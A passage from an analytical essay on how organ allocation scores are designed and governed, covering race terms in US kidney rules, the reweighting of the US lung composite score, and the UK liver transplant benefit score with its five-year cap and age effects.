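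The researchers who fitted the equation included race because it made estimates more accurate on average among the people they studied. They weren't setting transplant policy, and the people who used 20 as the threshold did so without deciding how kidney function should be estimated. Together, the two choices made some Black patients wait longer than equally ill white patients, though no one seems to have decided that they should. The ethical question was whether better average accuracy justified treating race as a fact about the kidneys when the errors would delay care for Black patients. Ten years of public argument about fairness in the kidney rule had not addressed that question.

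The network has since banned race-based variables from these estimates. From January 2023, it also required transplant programmes to identify Black candidates who had lost waiting time under the old equation and apply to have it restored. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, which is worth 1.7 points. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, and the rate among other candidates did not change significantly.

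Rates among Black candidates have since fallen by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* links this decline to barriers that keep people from getting onto the list. The rate fell equally fast among everyone else, so the decline does not show that the correction wore off. The barriers may well be serious, though, and restored time can help only people whom a hospital has already put on the list.

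The index that grades donated kidneys had a race term too. It rated a kidney from a Black donor as about 20% more likely to fail than an otherwise identical one, which led hospitals to discard more kidneys from Black donors. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports that when researchers removed the term and tested the index on 66,987 transplants, its ability to distinguish which kidneys would fail barely changed, from 0.640 to 0.639 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The network dropped the term in October 2024. The term had added almost no accuracy to weigh against its harm, and anyone with the data could have checked this years earlier.

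### The lung score and its weights

The dispute over boundaries for lungs went to court in 2017. Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a transplant, sued because lungs from just over the New Jersey border would have gone to a New Jersey resident, even one who was less ill. UNOS then replaced the territories with circles around each donor hospital, but the circles also created boundaries. OPTN's *Request for Feedback* gives the example of three candidates at similar distances from the donor, one of whom ranks last, however ill, because of the zone they are in.

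The lung composite allocation score, in force since March 2023, removed the zones. Every candidate gets a score out of 100 for each donor, and distance is one component among several. The weights changed on 7 May 2026, as OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out:

| Component | Points, 2023 | Points now |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year without a transplant (less survival, more points) | 25 | 23.61 |
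| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Earlier living donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

These numbers are maximums, and a candidate's score also depends on how the points rise toward them. Points for survival after transplant rise in a straight line, so a patient expected to live for half of the five years gets half the points. Points for urgency follow a steep curve, so a patient expected to live for half of the next year without a transplant gets only a sixth of them, and most of the rest go to patients close to death. Although the two maximums are equal, expected survival after transplant therefore counts for much more than urgency when patients are moderately ill.

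The 196 people who gave their views on the weights used a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare two considerations at a time, saying which matters more and by how much, and the method calculates the weights that best fit all the answers. Someone might say that urgency matters twice as much as survival after transplant and four times as much as efficient placement, and that survival matters twice as much as efficiency. The weights are then in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. If the same person had called survival and efficiency equally important, no set of weights would fit all three answers, and the best fit would be about 58%, 23% and 18%. The kidney committee ran a similar exercise in early 2022 for its own composite score, in which 431 participants compared considerations presented as patient profiles (OPTN, 2022).

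The method makes people's priorities explicit, and it let more people contribute than could fit in a committee meeting. But the participants came from the transplant community and may not have been typical even of that. Comparing two considerations also doesn't show what people think of the curves that set the points within each one. In slides from 2021, the OPTN asked the public directly whether urgency should count equally with survival after transplant or twice as much, and whether 10% was right for efficiency (OPTN, 2021). Those were good questions, but people who answered "equally" were not choosing to give a person with six months to live a sixth of the urgency points.

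In simulations by Valapour and colleagues, waiting-list deaths fell by 36% to 47% compared with the old score, and they fell most when urgency had more weight and distance had less. Early results seem consistent with this. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, reports more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths, with no loss of short-term survival after the operation. HealthDay's *Women Continue to Be Less Likely to Receive Lung Transplants Than Men* (2025) covers a comparison of the years before and after the change, in which women's transplant rate rose from about 68% of men's to 84%. The points for height probably helped, because women are shorter on average and fewer lungs fit them, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of those points from that of other changes.

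The new lung score handled blood type less well. Patients with type O can normally take lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to anyone. The older rules gave priority to candidates whose blood type was identical to the donor's, which kept many type O lungs for type O patients. The new score dropped that priority, and the modelling error over blood types hid the effect of doing so. Transplants for type O patients fell soon after the launch. In September 2023 the network rescaled the points so that type O received the full 5, type B about 2.2, type A 0.3 and type AB none. Rates improved, but two years later the committee was still working on the problem.

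### Two lung candidates

Two hypothetical adult patients illustrate the 2026 change. They have the same blood type, height and antibodies, and differ only in urgency, survival and distance.

- C can expect to live 120 of the next 365 days without a transplant, and 1,100 of the 1,826 days (five years) after one. C's hospital is 700 nautical miles from the donor.
- D can expect 300 days without a transplant and 1,400 days after one. D's hospital is 100 nautical miles away.

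The official formula for urgency points is *W* × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24, where *d* is the expected days of life in the next year and *W* is the maximum. With the 2023 maximum of 25, C gets 8.0 points and D gets 0.8. Survival points are *W* × *s*/1826, where *s* is the expected days of life after a transplant, which gives C 15.1 and D 19.2. Under the old distance formulas, C gets 7.9 points and D gets 8.8. C comes first, with a total of 31.0 points to D's 28.8.

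The change in May 2026 did two things. It raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15, and it replaced the old distance curves with a much steeper one. Calculated separately and together, they do this to the two patients:

| Weight on distance | Distance curve | C | D | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | old | 31.0 | 28.8 | C |
| 15 | old | 33.6 | 32.1 | C |
| 10 | new | 28.6 | 28.8 | D |
| 15 | new | 30.0 | 32.1 | D |

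The heavier weight alone would have left C in front, but the new curve reverses the order even at the old weight. A candidate used to lose about 1.3 points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles and now loses 9, nearly twice the points given for type O blood. Yet the public argument has been mostly about the five points that moved to distance from the other factors. A weight is easy to state and to object to, while the curve is in a table of formulas near the end of the policy document.

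### A vote three days after the committee's

The committee met on 14 October 2025 to prepare a plan for type O patients, which it would present to the Board two days later (OPTN, 2025). But HRSA had documented a rise in out-of-sequence allocation, in which organs go to someone other than the next candidate on the match run. The rise coincided with the new score, and the Board told the committee to address it before blood type. The change was intended to put fewer, nearer hospitals at the top of the list, in the hope that organ coordinators would follow it more often.

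The committee looked at simulations on 17 November. In the version that the Board later adopted, lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less, and the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, though this could have been chance. According to OPTN (2025), members were cautious partly because out-of-sequence placements were already falling and short patients and children would probably lose some access. One member also calculated that working through 20 patients could take 11 hours wherever the hospitals were, because after the first hour each hospital has half an hour to reply for each patient. If coordinators were departing from the list's order because replies were slow, the distance weight would do little about it.

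HRSA's representatives replied that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, and that lawsuits were diverting money from patients. They also said the estimated effect on deaths was small and partly speculative. That was fair, but the estimated benefits came from the same simulations. All twelve members who voted recommended no change for now. When asked to name a fallback, nine chose the 15% weight with the steeper curve and three abstained.

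Three days later the Board adopted the fallback by 30 votes to 2, as an emergency action, OPTN (2025) reports. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reforms organ procurement* describes how HRSA had separated this new Board from the contractor and filled its 34 seats through a national special election. The Board was entitled to overrule its experts, and people outside a specialty may be better placed to notice when its rules don't work in practice. Still, the reason it gave for changing the weights was odd. Some coordinators were not following the ranking, so the Board changed it to one they might follow, which gave people with no vote on the weights some influence over them.

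The public could comment only afterwards. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the two directors of a Florida lung programme argue that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers, so the change penalises only the willing ones. Neeraj Sinha, writing in a personal capacity, points out that nobody has modelled the combined effect of the three changes affecting blood type since 2023. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also opposes the change and expects it to make access depend more on where patients live. These critics have a good case on the evidence the committee had, though results under the new weights could still prove them wrong. The emergency action expires after twelve months, in May 2027, unless the Board makes it permanent.

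### Where the statistics and the aims come apart

*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reviewed 127 articles on American organ scores and found that the scores' statistical design does not always match their stated ethical aims. Part of its criticism concerns differences between organs. The liver score ranks patients by urgency, the kidney rule uses expected survival for the best organs, and the lung score combines the two. This part seems overstated, because the same values can support different aims for different organs. A patient whose kidneys fail can usually live on dialysis, but liver failure has no comparable treatment.

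The old lung score was supposed to balance urgency against benefit, but it predicted survival without a transplant much better than survival after one. Researchers compared its predictions with outcomes for 11,539 candidates and 9,377 recipients. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, its predictions rated 0.85 for survival without a transplant and 0.58 for survival after one. A score that predicts survival after a transplant this poorly cannot do much to direct lungs to the people who will benefit longest, however much weight a committee gives to benefit.

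This makes the choice of equal weights in the newer score look less justified. The statisticians called five-year predictions about as reliable as one-year ones, but that is little reassurance if the one-year predictions were close to guesswork. The equations have changed since and may be better. Weak predictions also tend to be similar for most patients, so 25 points for benefit may separate candidates less than 25 points for urgency. Even with better equations, the score can include only predicted benefit, while the committee's ethical argument for equal weights was about actual benefit.

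### Who decided, and what the delay bought

| | Kidneys | Lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the aim | Congress and the federal regulation in outline, then the kidney committee | The same law, then the lung committee |
| Set the numbers | Statisticians fitted the survival formula; the committee proposed the 20% line and the points, and the Board approved them | Statisticians fitted the predictions; the committee proposed the weights and curves, and the Board approved them, then changed them in 2025 |
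| Wrote the code | UNOS | UNOS |
| Could object | Patients and doctors through public comment; federal civil-rights lawyers | Patients and doctors, before the 2021 vote but only after the 2025 one; patients could also sue |

Technical staff sometimes notice a value choice that others have missed. UNOS data scientists once called Robinson to ask how many decimal places a patient's score should have. They could calculate 15, and Robinson's first thought was to use them all. The callers explained that a difference in the fifteenth place meant nothing medically, so two patients who differed only there were tied. Using every decimal would rank one above the other on a meaningless difference that looked like a medical reason. The callers thought a wider group should decide how to handle ties.

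Consultation on this scale is slow, and the delay harmed patients. Nine years into the kidney rewrite, the Butler Eagle complained in an editorial that people were dying every week that officials waited. The network forecast that the final rule would save 8,400 life-years annually, so adopting it two years sooner would have saved nearly 17,000. Nobody can identify the patients who lost those years, so no one spoke for them at the hearings.

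But nobody had devised the final rule in 2004. A quick decision would probably have produced the ranking by life-years that the doctors wanted, and the legal objection to using age might have come only after that ranking was in force. The objections improved the rule a good deal. Those about age mattered most, because the original proposal would have pushed older patients down the list for every kidney, and the final rule does so for a fifth of kidneys. People who lose under the present rule can at least find out why the network chose it and what it rejected. That justifies some delay, though it is hard to believe the process needed ten years. The lung score took about four, from a concept paper in 2019 to a Board vote in 2021 and use in 2023, and that included a public exercise on the weights and a two-month comment period.

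The 2025 vote saved much less time than it seemed to. The Board declared an emergency in November, but the new weights did not take effect until May, more than five months later. The Board could have held a comment period as long as the one in 2021 and still had three months left.

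## The United Kingdom's liver score and the surgeon who receives the offer

The American lung committee had to decide how many points to give urgency and how many to give benefit. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom's liver score has instead ranked most adults who need a liver solely by how much longer each would probably live if they received the liver on offer. The score measures urgency and benefit in the same unit, years of life, so nobody had to vote on how to weight them. The same disagreement arose over the time horizon, which the designers set at five years.

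NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that matches donated organs with patients, runs the score as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme. Under the earlier rules, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, as *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) explains. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the change was meant to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

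These aims go back to a working unit set up in November 2013. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the unit had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later it recommended ranking by "transplant benefit" to the Liver Advisory Group, the committee that writes the liver policy. The unit's instructions covered only deaths and survival, so they had already ruled out giving a system credit for making the wait more bearable.

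### How the score ranks patients

The score applies to livers from donors after brain death, whose hearts are still beating when surgeons remove the organs. Patients in immediate danger get the first offers, along with some children and people who need more than one organ. If none of them takes the liver, the October 2025 policy works like this:

1. The computer makes a random draw. With 90% probability, the liver goes to the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. With 10% probability, it goes to patients with a "variant syndrome", a condition that can justify a transplant even though the usual measures of severity miss it.
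2. On the larger list, the computer keeps patients who weigh within 20 kilograms of the donor and applies some priorities between blood groups.
3. For each patient, it predicts survival over the next five years with this liver, and survival over the same five years without a transplant.
4. It subtracts the second prediction from the first. The result is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

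The British policy calculates a patient's score to five decimal places, and if two patients tie, the one with the lower registration number ranks higher. Data scientists had wondered how many decimal places an American patient's score should have.

The random draw is a value choice made outside the score. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a patient from the variant list whose constant itching made sleep almost impossible. Such itching can ruin a life without shortening it much, so a score based on survival would probably rank this patient low. The policy therefore reserves a tenth of the livers for this group and ranks its members by waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 491 livers that the draw sent to the variant list and 4,419 that it sent to the other list. The 10% reflects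 the group's share of new registrations, which is a reasonable basis, but one could also argue for a share based on how much the patients suffer.

Sources disagree about how many facts go into the score. The October 2025 policy lists 16 about the patient and 6 about the donor, including ages, blood results and the size of any tumour. An analysis by Arvind Narayanan, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas in the newsletter AI Snake Oil puts the total at 28. Both counts may have been correct when published. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) has a table with 28 entries if age and age squared count separately, and a later update simplified the models.

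Hospitals supply the patient data for the match run, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) requires them to update it regularly so that the run reflects each patient's latest condition. If a hospital forgets to report a worse blood result, its patient can be placed too low on the list.

### Five years and a whole lifetime

The models predict how long a patient will live on average, counting at most five years. If someone had an even chance of dying after exactly one year or living past five, the prediction would be three years, the average of one and five. The prediction would be the same whether living past five meant living six years or forty.

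The table shows two invented patients, one aged 30 and the other aged 62 and less likely to survive the wait. It gives each patient's expected years of life with the transplant minus those without it.

| Years counted | 30-year-old | 62-year-old | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 − 4.0 = 0.6 | 4.3 − 2.5 = 1.8 | 62-year-old |
| 10 | 8.5 − 6.5 = 2.0 | 7.4 − 3.0 = 4.4 | 62-year-old |
| Whole lifetime | 33 − 11 = 22 | 14 − 3 = 11 | 30-year-old |

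The younger patient would gain twice as much as the older one over a lifetime, but only a third as much over five years. Both predictions are correct, but the model was set to count only the first five years, which excludes nearly all of what a transplant would do for the younger patient.

In the middle row, the obvious remedy of counting a few more years, here up to ten, widens the older patient's lead from 1.2 years to 2.4. Most of the younger patient's benefit comes decades later, so a somewhat longer limit mainly raises the older patient's chance of dying without a transplant within the period counted. With other figures, ten years might be enough to reverse the order, but a committee could extend the limit in good faith and leave younger patients no better off.

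Under the five-year limit, the 30-year-old can overtake the 62-year-old only by becoming much more ill. The younger patient is expected to live 4.6 years with a transplant, so their expected survival without one would have to fall from 4.0 years to below 2.8, close to the older patient's 2.5. The two predictions with a transplant, 4.6 and 4.3 years, are so similar that the ranking depends almost entirely on who would die sooner without one.

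AI Snake Oil reports that this holds for the real list too. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the model predicts that most groups will live for about 4.5 of those five years, and the benefit half of the score differs little between them. Better modelling of survival after transplant was supposed to be the main reason for adopting the score, but in practice the score mostly ranks patients by need, as the simpler formula before it did.

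That has some merit. The lifetime row assumes that a 30-year-old who misses this liver will never get another, but a patient who can expect to live for four of the next five years will probably have other offers, while the 62-year-old may not. A service that wants to save both patients should often treat the more urgent one first. But this is an argument for ranking by urgency, and NHS Blood and Transplant told the public that livers would go to those who would benefit most. Waiting can also harm patients who survive it. One patient in the joint statement, aged 39 at transplant, waited more than three years and by the second year could do little except nap on the sofa.

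Counting whole lifetimes would create a different problem by favouring the young for almost every liver, much as the 2008 American proposal would have done for almost every kidney. No time horizon is neutral between a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old, so someone has to choose one and be able to defend it.

### Why the designers chose five years

The designers do not seem to have chosen five years on ethical grounds. AI Snake Oil quotes their explanation that "data were readily available" for this length of follow-up and not for longer periods. That is a normal statistical reason for choosing what a model should predict, but the scheme also required a decision about which years should count. By stopping at five, the designers gave every later year a value of zero, which was certainly wrong, even though any rough estimate of those years would have been uncertain.

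Even the practical reason applied to only half of the score. Follow-up data after transplants were plentiful, but most people leave the waiting list within two years because they get a transplant, die or become unsuitable. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) acknowledges that few deaths were recorded beyond two years and that estimates of survival on the list might therefore be unreliable. The data were therefore weaker for predicting survival without a transplant, which largely determined the ranking.

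In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group pointed out through official channels that capping survival at five years would understate how much younger patients had to gain. It said the model did not account for the additional years of life lost when a young person dies, and added that a long wait can deprive a young adult of a career or a family. Children had some protection because certain livers went to them first, but young adults would have to compete with everyone else. The designers kept the cap. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the designers may not have realised how strong the effect would be, and note that the developers were still discussing the cap in print in 2024 without mentioning its effect on young patients.

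This makes it hard to say that the designers didn't know. The warning described the specific mechanism and reached the people who could have acted on it. They could reasonably have disagreed, since a patient group is an interested party and a longer horizon would have lowered other patients' priority, but then they owed the group an answer.

Age was also a direct input to the score. The designers had originally chosen the factors for clinical relevance alone, and in its 2020 paper NHS Blood and Transplant tested which were statistically significant predictors. Age significantly predicted survival on the waiting list, for patients with and without cancer, but not survival after a transplant in either group. Being older therefore raised the score, which subtracted predicted survival on the waiting list from predicted survival after a transplant, because it lowered the former and had little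 effect on the latter.

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), a modelling study in The Lancet Healthy Longevity, Attia and colleagues found that predicted benefit rises with age. PSC Support quotes their most striking comparison, which uses UKELD, the British scale of liver disease severity. Older patients with scores below the minimum for joining the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with scores above 60, which indicates very severe disease. The urgency defence does not explain this well. Older people may well die sooner than younger people with the same blood results, but it's difficult to believe that someone too well to be listed needs a liver more than a 30-year-old with severe disease.

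### Sarah Meredith's score

The dispute became public in November 2023, when the Financial Times told the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. According to AI Snake Oil's summary of the story, Meredith found out by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about how it worked, and when she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She also learned that no doctor could override the score and that she couldn't appeal against it.

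Meredith eventually found a web app that calculates the score, built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who co-wrote the study of age with Attia. By changing only the age entered in the app, she could see how strongly it affected the result. A patient can learn a lot this way without understanding the equations.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that this was wrong. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 by other routes. These figures show that Trivedi's claim was too strong, but they do little to answer the complaint about fairness without the number of people who were waiting and how ill they were. About two-thirds of these young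 adults also got their livers by a route that did not use the score.

The 2021 simulation paper gives a better idea of the size of the gap. In a study of the scheme's first year, 44% of patients aged 17 to 39 received one of the livers, compared with 55% of those in their sixties. Some of that difference may be justified if the older patients were sicker. In response to a BBC report that young people wait four times longer, the British Liver Trust (2023) pointed to another cause of long waits, which was that the number of adults waiting had grown by half since 2019/20.

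Trivedi's patients also objected that the score does not account for how people came to have liver disease. Younger patients were often born with it or developed it as children, whereas some older patients had damaged their livers by drinking. Narayanan and colleagues see this as a sign that automation favours utilitarian ethics, because years of life are easier to count than what people deserve. No committee would want to decide how large the penalty for drinking should be. Narayanan and colleagues are right that it is tempting to rank patients by what is easy to count, but the claim that an algorithm dictates the ethical framework goes too far. The American lung score gives points to children and to people who once donated an organ, and the British scheme sets aside livers for variant syndromes. The designers of the liver score chose to rank patients by a single consideration when they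 could have added others.

### The cancer anomaly and the fourteen simulations

The score also had a fault that nobody defended. Attia and colleagues described it in a 2023 letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Changing a patient's record from no cancer to cancer raised the predicted survival without a transplant, which lowered the score and the patient's priority for a liver.

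This happened because the scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people. Each model started from the survival curve of a reference patient and adjusted it for the details of the patient being scored. One reference patient was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related disease who had joined the list in 2006, and the other was a 57-year-old man with a small tumour who had joined in 2009. Each model could look sensible by itself, so the absurdity appeared only when someone scored the same patient with both.

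The scheme's monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group agreed to look into it. Statisticians then simulated 14 versions of the score using data from the scheme's first year, which covered 559 donors and 1,194 patients, 21% of whom had liver cancer. Some of the 2021 paper's results are below. "Patient-years" are the total years the whole group would be expected to live.

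| Version | Died or became too ill | Livers with a cancer patient first | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the score then in use) | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| 4 | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| 9 | 47 | 18% | 3,826 |
| 10 | 42 | 23% | 3,725 |
| 14 | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The scheme's official aims were more years of life and fewer deaths. Of the 14 versions, number 4 had the most patient-years and number 10 had the fewest deaths. The working unit rejected both. It ruled out any version that put cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers, and the two that gave them more than their share of the list. The unit therefore put fairness between diseases ahead of the official aims. This was probably a good judgment, but it was the unit's own and could not have come from a simulation.

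The unit also preferred version 9 to the other versions that used real survival curves, but then set it aside because the curves did not match what clinicians saw in practice. The statisticians built new curves from published research, which was defensible given how few deaths the original data contained after two years. But this affected the comparison. The patient-years in the table come from the survival curves of version 12, one of the candidates, so versions built on similar curves had an advantage that is hard to measure. None of the figures should be taken literally, since 61 people actually died or became too ill that year, more than in any simulation.

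In November 2021 the unit recommended version 14, and the Liver Advisory Group had to decide whether to accept it. The paper acknowledged that more livers would go to older patients, because people with liver cancer tend to be older. The share of patients aged 17 to 39 who got a liver would fall from the actual 44% to 38%, and the share of those in their sixties would rise from 55% to 63%. Correcting one unfairness was therefore expected to worsen another, and six years after the patient group's warning, the people choosing the numbers knew this. They attributed the effect on age to the cancer patients and did not discuss the cap.

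NHS Blood and Transplant changed the estimates and the baselines on 4 October 2022, almost three years after the advisory group had agreed to review them. It made another adjustment in May 2023. Being in hospital had been a statistically significant predictor for patients without cancer, but its effect was set to zero after the scheme's overseers discussed it. Whether someone is in hospital depends partly on a doctor's decision to admit them, so there are respectable reasons to leave it out. A committee had to decide whether to include it, because statistical significance shows only that a factor helps to predict survival.

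### Forty-five minutes and one named patient

The surgeon who gets the call cannot change any of this. Under the October 2025 policy, the centre has 45 minutes to answer an offer. If the offer names a patient, the centre may accept only for that patient. The policy makes the surgeon responsible for deciding whether to use the organ, weighing the condition of the donor and the recipient against the risk of waiting for a better one.

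If the same surgeon treated both the 30-year-old and the 62-year-old and was offered a liver for the 62-year-old, the surgeon could accept or decline it but, like an American surgeon, could not give it to the younger patient.

Surgeons often use their power to decline. The ninety-month review found that a donor's liver typically went through two named offers, but could go through as many as 18. One patient received 34 offers. Many of the livers that surgeons declined for one patient were later transplanted into another, as expected when patients differ in how much risk they can take.

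Declines can also change who chooses the recipient. Once a liver has been declined for seven named patients because of the donor or the organ, the coordinators offer it to every centre at once, which the policy calls a fast track. A centre can then accept it for any suitable patient on its own list. If several centres want it, the one whose patient ranks highest on the score usually gets priority. In the scheme's first ninety months, surgeons transplanted 777 fast-tracked livers, compared with 2,598 that went to the named patients on the two main lists. A surgeon could not easily use the fast track to help a favourite patient, since it requires seven refusals and other centres can compete for the liver. But for a fair number of livers, doctors chose the recipient after offers based on the score had failed.

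The policy leaves some room for bargaining over the most urgent cases. If a centre has two patients on the super-urgent list and wants a liver for the lower-ranked one, its surgeon can ask the surgeons whose patients rank in between to agree. A centre with a new super-urgent patient can also ask another centre to give up a liver it has already accepted for someone less ill. Surgeons can therefore redirect an organ from one patient to another, but only if colleagues with their own patients to protect agree.

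### When the centre picks the recipient

The same surgeon has far more freedom when the donor was declared dead after their heart stopped, which is called circulatory death. These livers go first to the centre whose zone the donor was in, and the centre may give them to anyone on its waiting list. If such a liver arrived the following night, the surgeon could give it to the 30-year-old without asking anybody's permission. According to the policy, most centres choose the patient in greatest need, but the many other factors it lists for consideration include the cause of the disease and how long the liver is likely to spend outside a body.

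Some young patients who rank low on the score may get a transplant sooner by accepting one of these livers, which PSC Support's *NLOS* calls a "lifeline". The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts usually diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties, and it credits clinicians with using their freedom to shorten these patients' waits. But the October 2025 policy puts the chance that such a transplant fails at about twice that for a liver from a donor after brain death.

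Another drawback of the centre's freedom is that a surgeon's judgment is much harder to check than the score. Meredith used Harrison's app to find out how the score treated someone of her age, and Attia and colleagues could test it on thousands of imaginary patients. Nobody can test a surgeon's judgment in these ways. If one centre favoured the young and another favoured those who had waited longest, patients would have trouble discovering it, let alone objecting. Discretion may still produce better choices, because the surgeon knows the patients and can see things that the score's 22 variables leave out.

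On 27 March 2020, because of the pandemic, the medical team at NHS Blood and Transplant and the chair of the Liver Advisory Group agreed that centres could consider a named offer for any of their patients. The computer still named a patient in each offer, but centres did not have to follow its choice until named offers resumed on 9 July. Surgeons performed 140 planned adult liver transplants during that period.

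A few people gave clinicians the power to redirect livers within their own centres and took it away 15 weeks later, which shows that the limits on the surgeon have little to do with the software. Whether British surgeons decide who gets a liver therefore depends on the particular liver and when it is offered.

### Eight days in September

Technical staff were responsible for one change to the liver scheme. The ninety-month review records that an "unexpected and untested" change went into the scheme on 11 September 2019, when NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new versions of its kidney and pancreas schemes. The change altered how many patients appeared as named candidates on the match run, and staff removed it on 19 September.

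No committee had asked for this change, and no one had weighed one group's claims against another's. It was an error, and responsibility for it lies with those who wrote, tested and released the software, including whoever allowed a release without checking its effect on liver allocation. Eight days is not trivial, because a patient who misses a place on the list can die.

The programmers' mistake lasted just over a week because there was a correct version to go back to, but the five-year cap has shaped the ranking since 2018. The software applied the cap exactly as specified. When a rule works as written, software tests will pass, and the only people likely to notice a problem are those who think the rule itself is unfair.

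### Deaths on the waiting list

The main defence of the scheme is that fewer people have died waiting. AI Snake Oil criticises the scheme but accepts follow-up studies showing that the score saves more lives than the rules it replaced. The seven patient groups also say they understand that deaths on the list have fallen. If that is right, returning to the old system would harm people, including some young people.

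In the ninety-month review, the improvement looks less steady. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The two-year figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has ranged from 9% to 14% since. The pandemic and the growing list will account for some of the worse results, since even a perfect ranking can't make up for a shortage of livers.

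It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the score. In March 2018, the UK began ranking patients by predicted benefit and also began sharing livers nationally. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing produced part of the gain by getting livers to very ill patients in regions that had been short of them. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly. This fits their view that the score is mainly a good measure of need, and it suggests that the scheme could keep much of its benefit if it treated age differently.

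### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the scheme and asked patients and the public for their views. Its medical director and senior managers would make the final decisions, according to the British Liver Trust. In April 2025 the seven patient groups asked for the years beyond the cap to count for more, for the calculation to be published and peer-reviewed, and for quality of life to be considered to some extent.

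A draft of the review accepted a good part of this. PSC Support's response of September 2025 describes its main recommendations:

- an appeals process, so that someone can challenge a patient's priority
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a calculator that patients and doctors can use to work out a score
- measures of quality of life and other signs of need, alongside the severity of the disease
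- one system for all patients, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses in place of a separate variant list.

PSC Support points out that the calculator and the appeals process depend on each other, because people cannot contest a number they have never seen. At present, a surgeon who thinks a patient's score is wrong can wait for a liver from a different kind of donor. An appeals process would also let the surgeon make the case openly and get an answer, though someone else would still make the decision.

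The recommendation on age is harder to assess. Narayanan and colleagues dislike simply removing age from a model, because what a model predicts usually matters more than the facts it uses. Removing it here would help with one complaint, because two people with the same blood results would get much the same prediction for the wait. An older patient would no longer overtake a younger one just by being older. But the score would still stop counting at five years. If age does make the wait more dangerous, the score would also predict deaths slightly less well, and a few more older patients might die as a result. The hardest part of the decision is how far to go, and "unadjusted" leaves that open.

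PSC Support's most serious complaint is about adjustments that the advisory group and its working units had agreed but that, as the draft review acknowledged, had gone unimplemented for more than five years. The charity wants them finished before or alongside the redesign, with adequate computer systems. Such delays give some power to the people who set the IT schedule, who appear in no account of the scheme's ethics. If a committee agrees that a group of patients deserves higher priority, the old priority stays in force until the IT change is made.

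By the start of 2026 the review was complete. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2024 study of age, so a critic of the score now has a large part in replacing it. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) said its statisticians were helping to evaluate and implement the changes, with the aim that no patients should be disadvantaged. That can't be meant quite literally, because the number of livers is fixed and moving one patient up the list moves another down.

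Livers from donors after circulatory death are a growing part of the system, and the score does not govern them. In the *Medical Director Bulletin*, Debbie Macklam, NHS Blood and Transplant's head of service development, puts the ratio of these donors to donors after brain death at about 60 to 40. In July 2026 NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments, reported in *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* that surgeons had transplanted 309 of the 727 such livers donated in 2024–25. Its draft guidance supports a technique that restores blood flow to the organs before surgeons remove them, which could allow about 150 more liver transplants a year. Unless the redesign changes the rules for these livers, the centres will choose who gets them.

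## When people depart from the ranked list: kidneys placed out of sequence

British surgeons choose who gets a liver from a donor after circulatory death, as policy allows. In the United States, people also chose the recipients of more than a fifth of the deceased-donor kidneys transplanted in 2024, but generally in breach of policy. The US kidney rule came out of ten years of public argument, but it can only work if people follow the ranking. Transplant centres can depart from the ranking by declining offers, and the regional organisations that make the offers can also depart from it.

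### How a centre answers an offer

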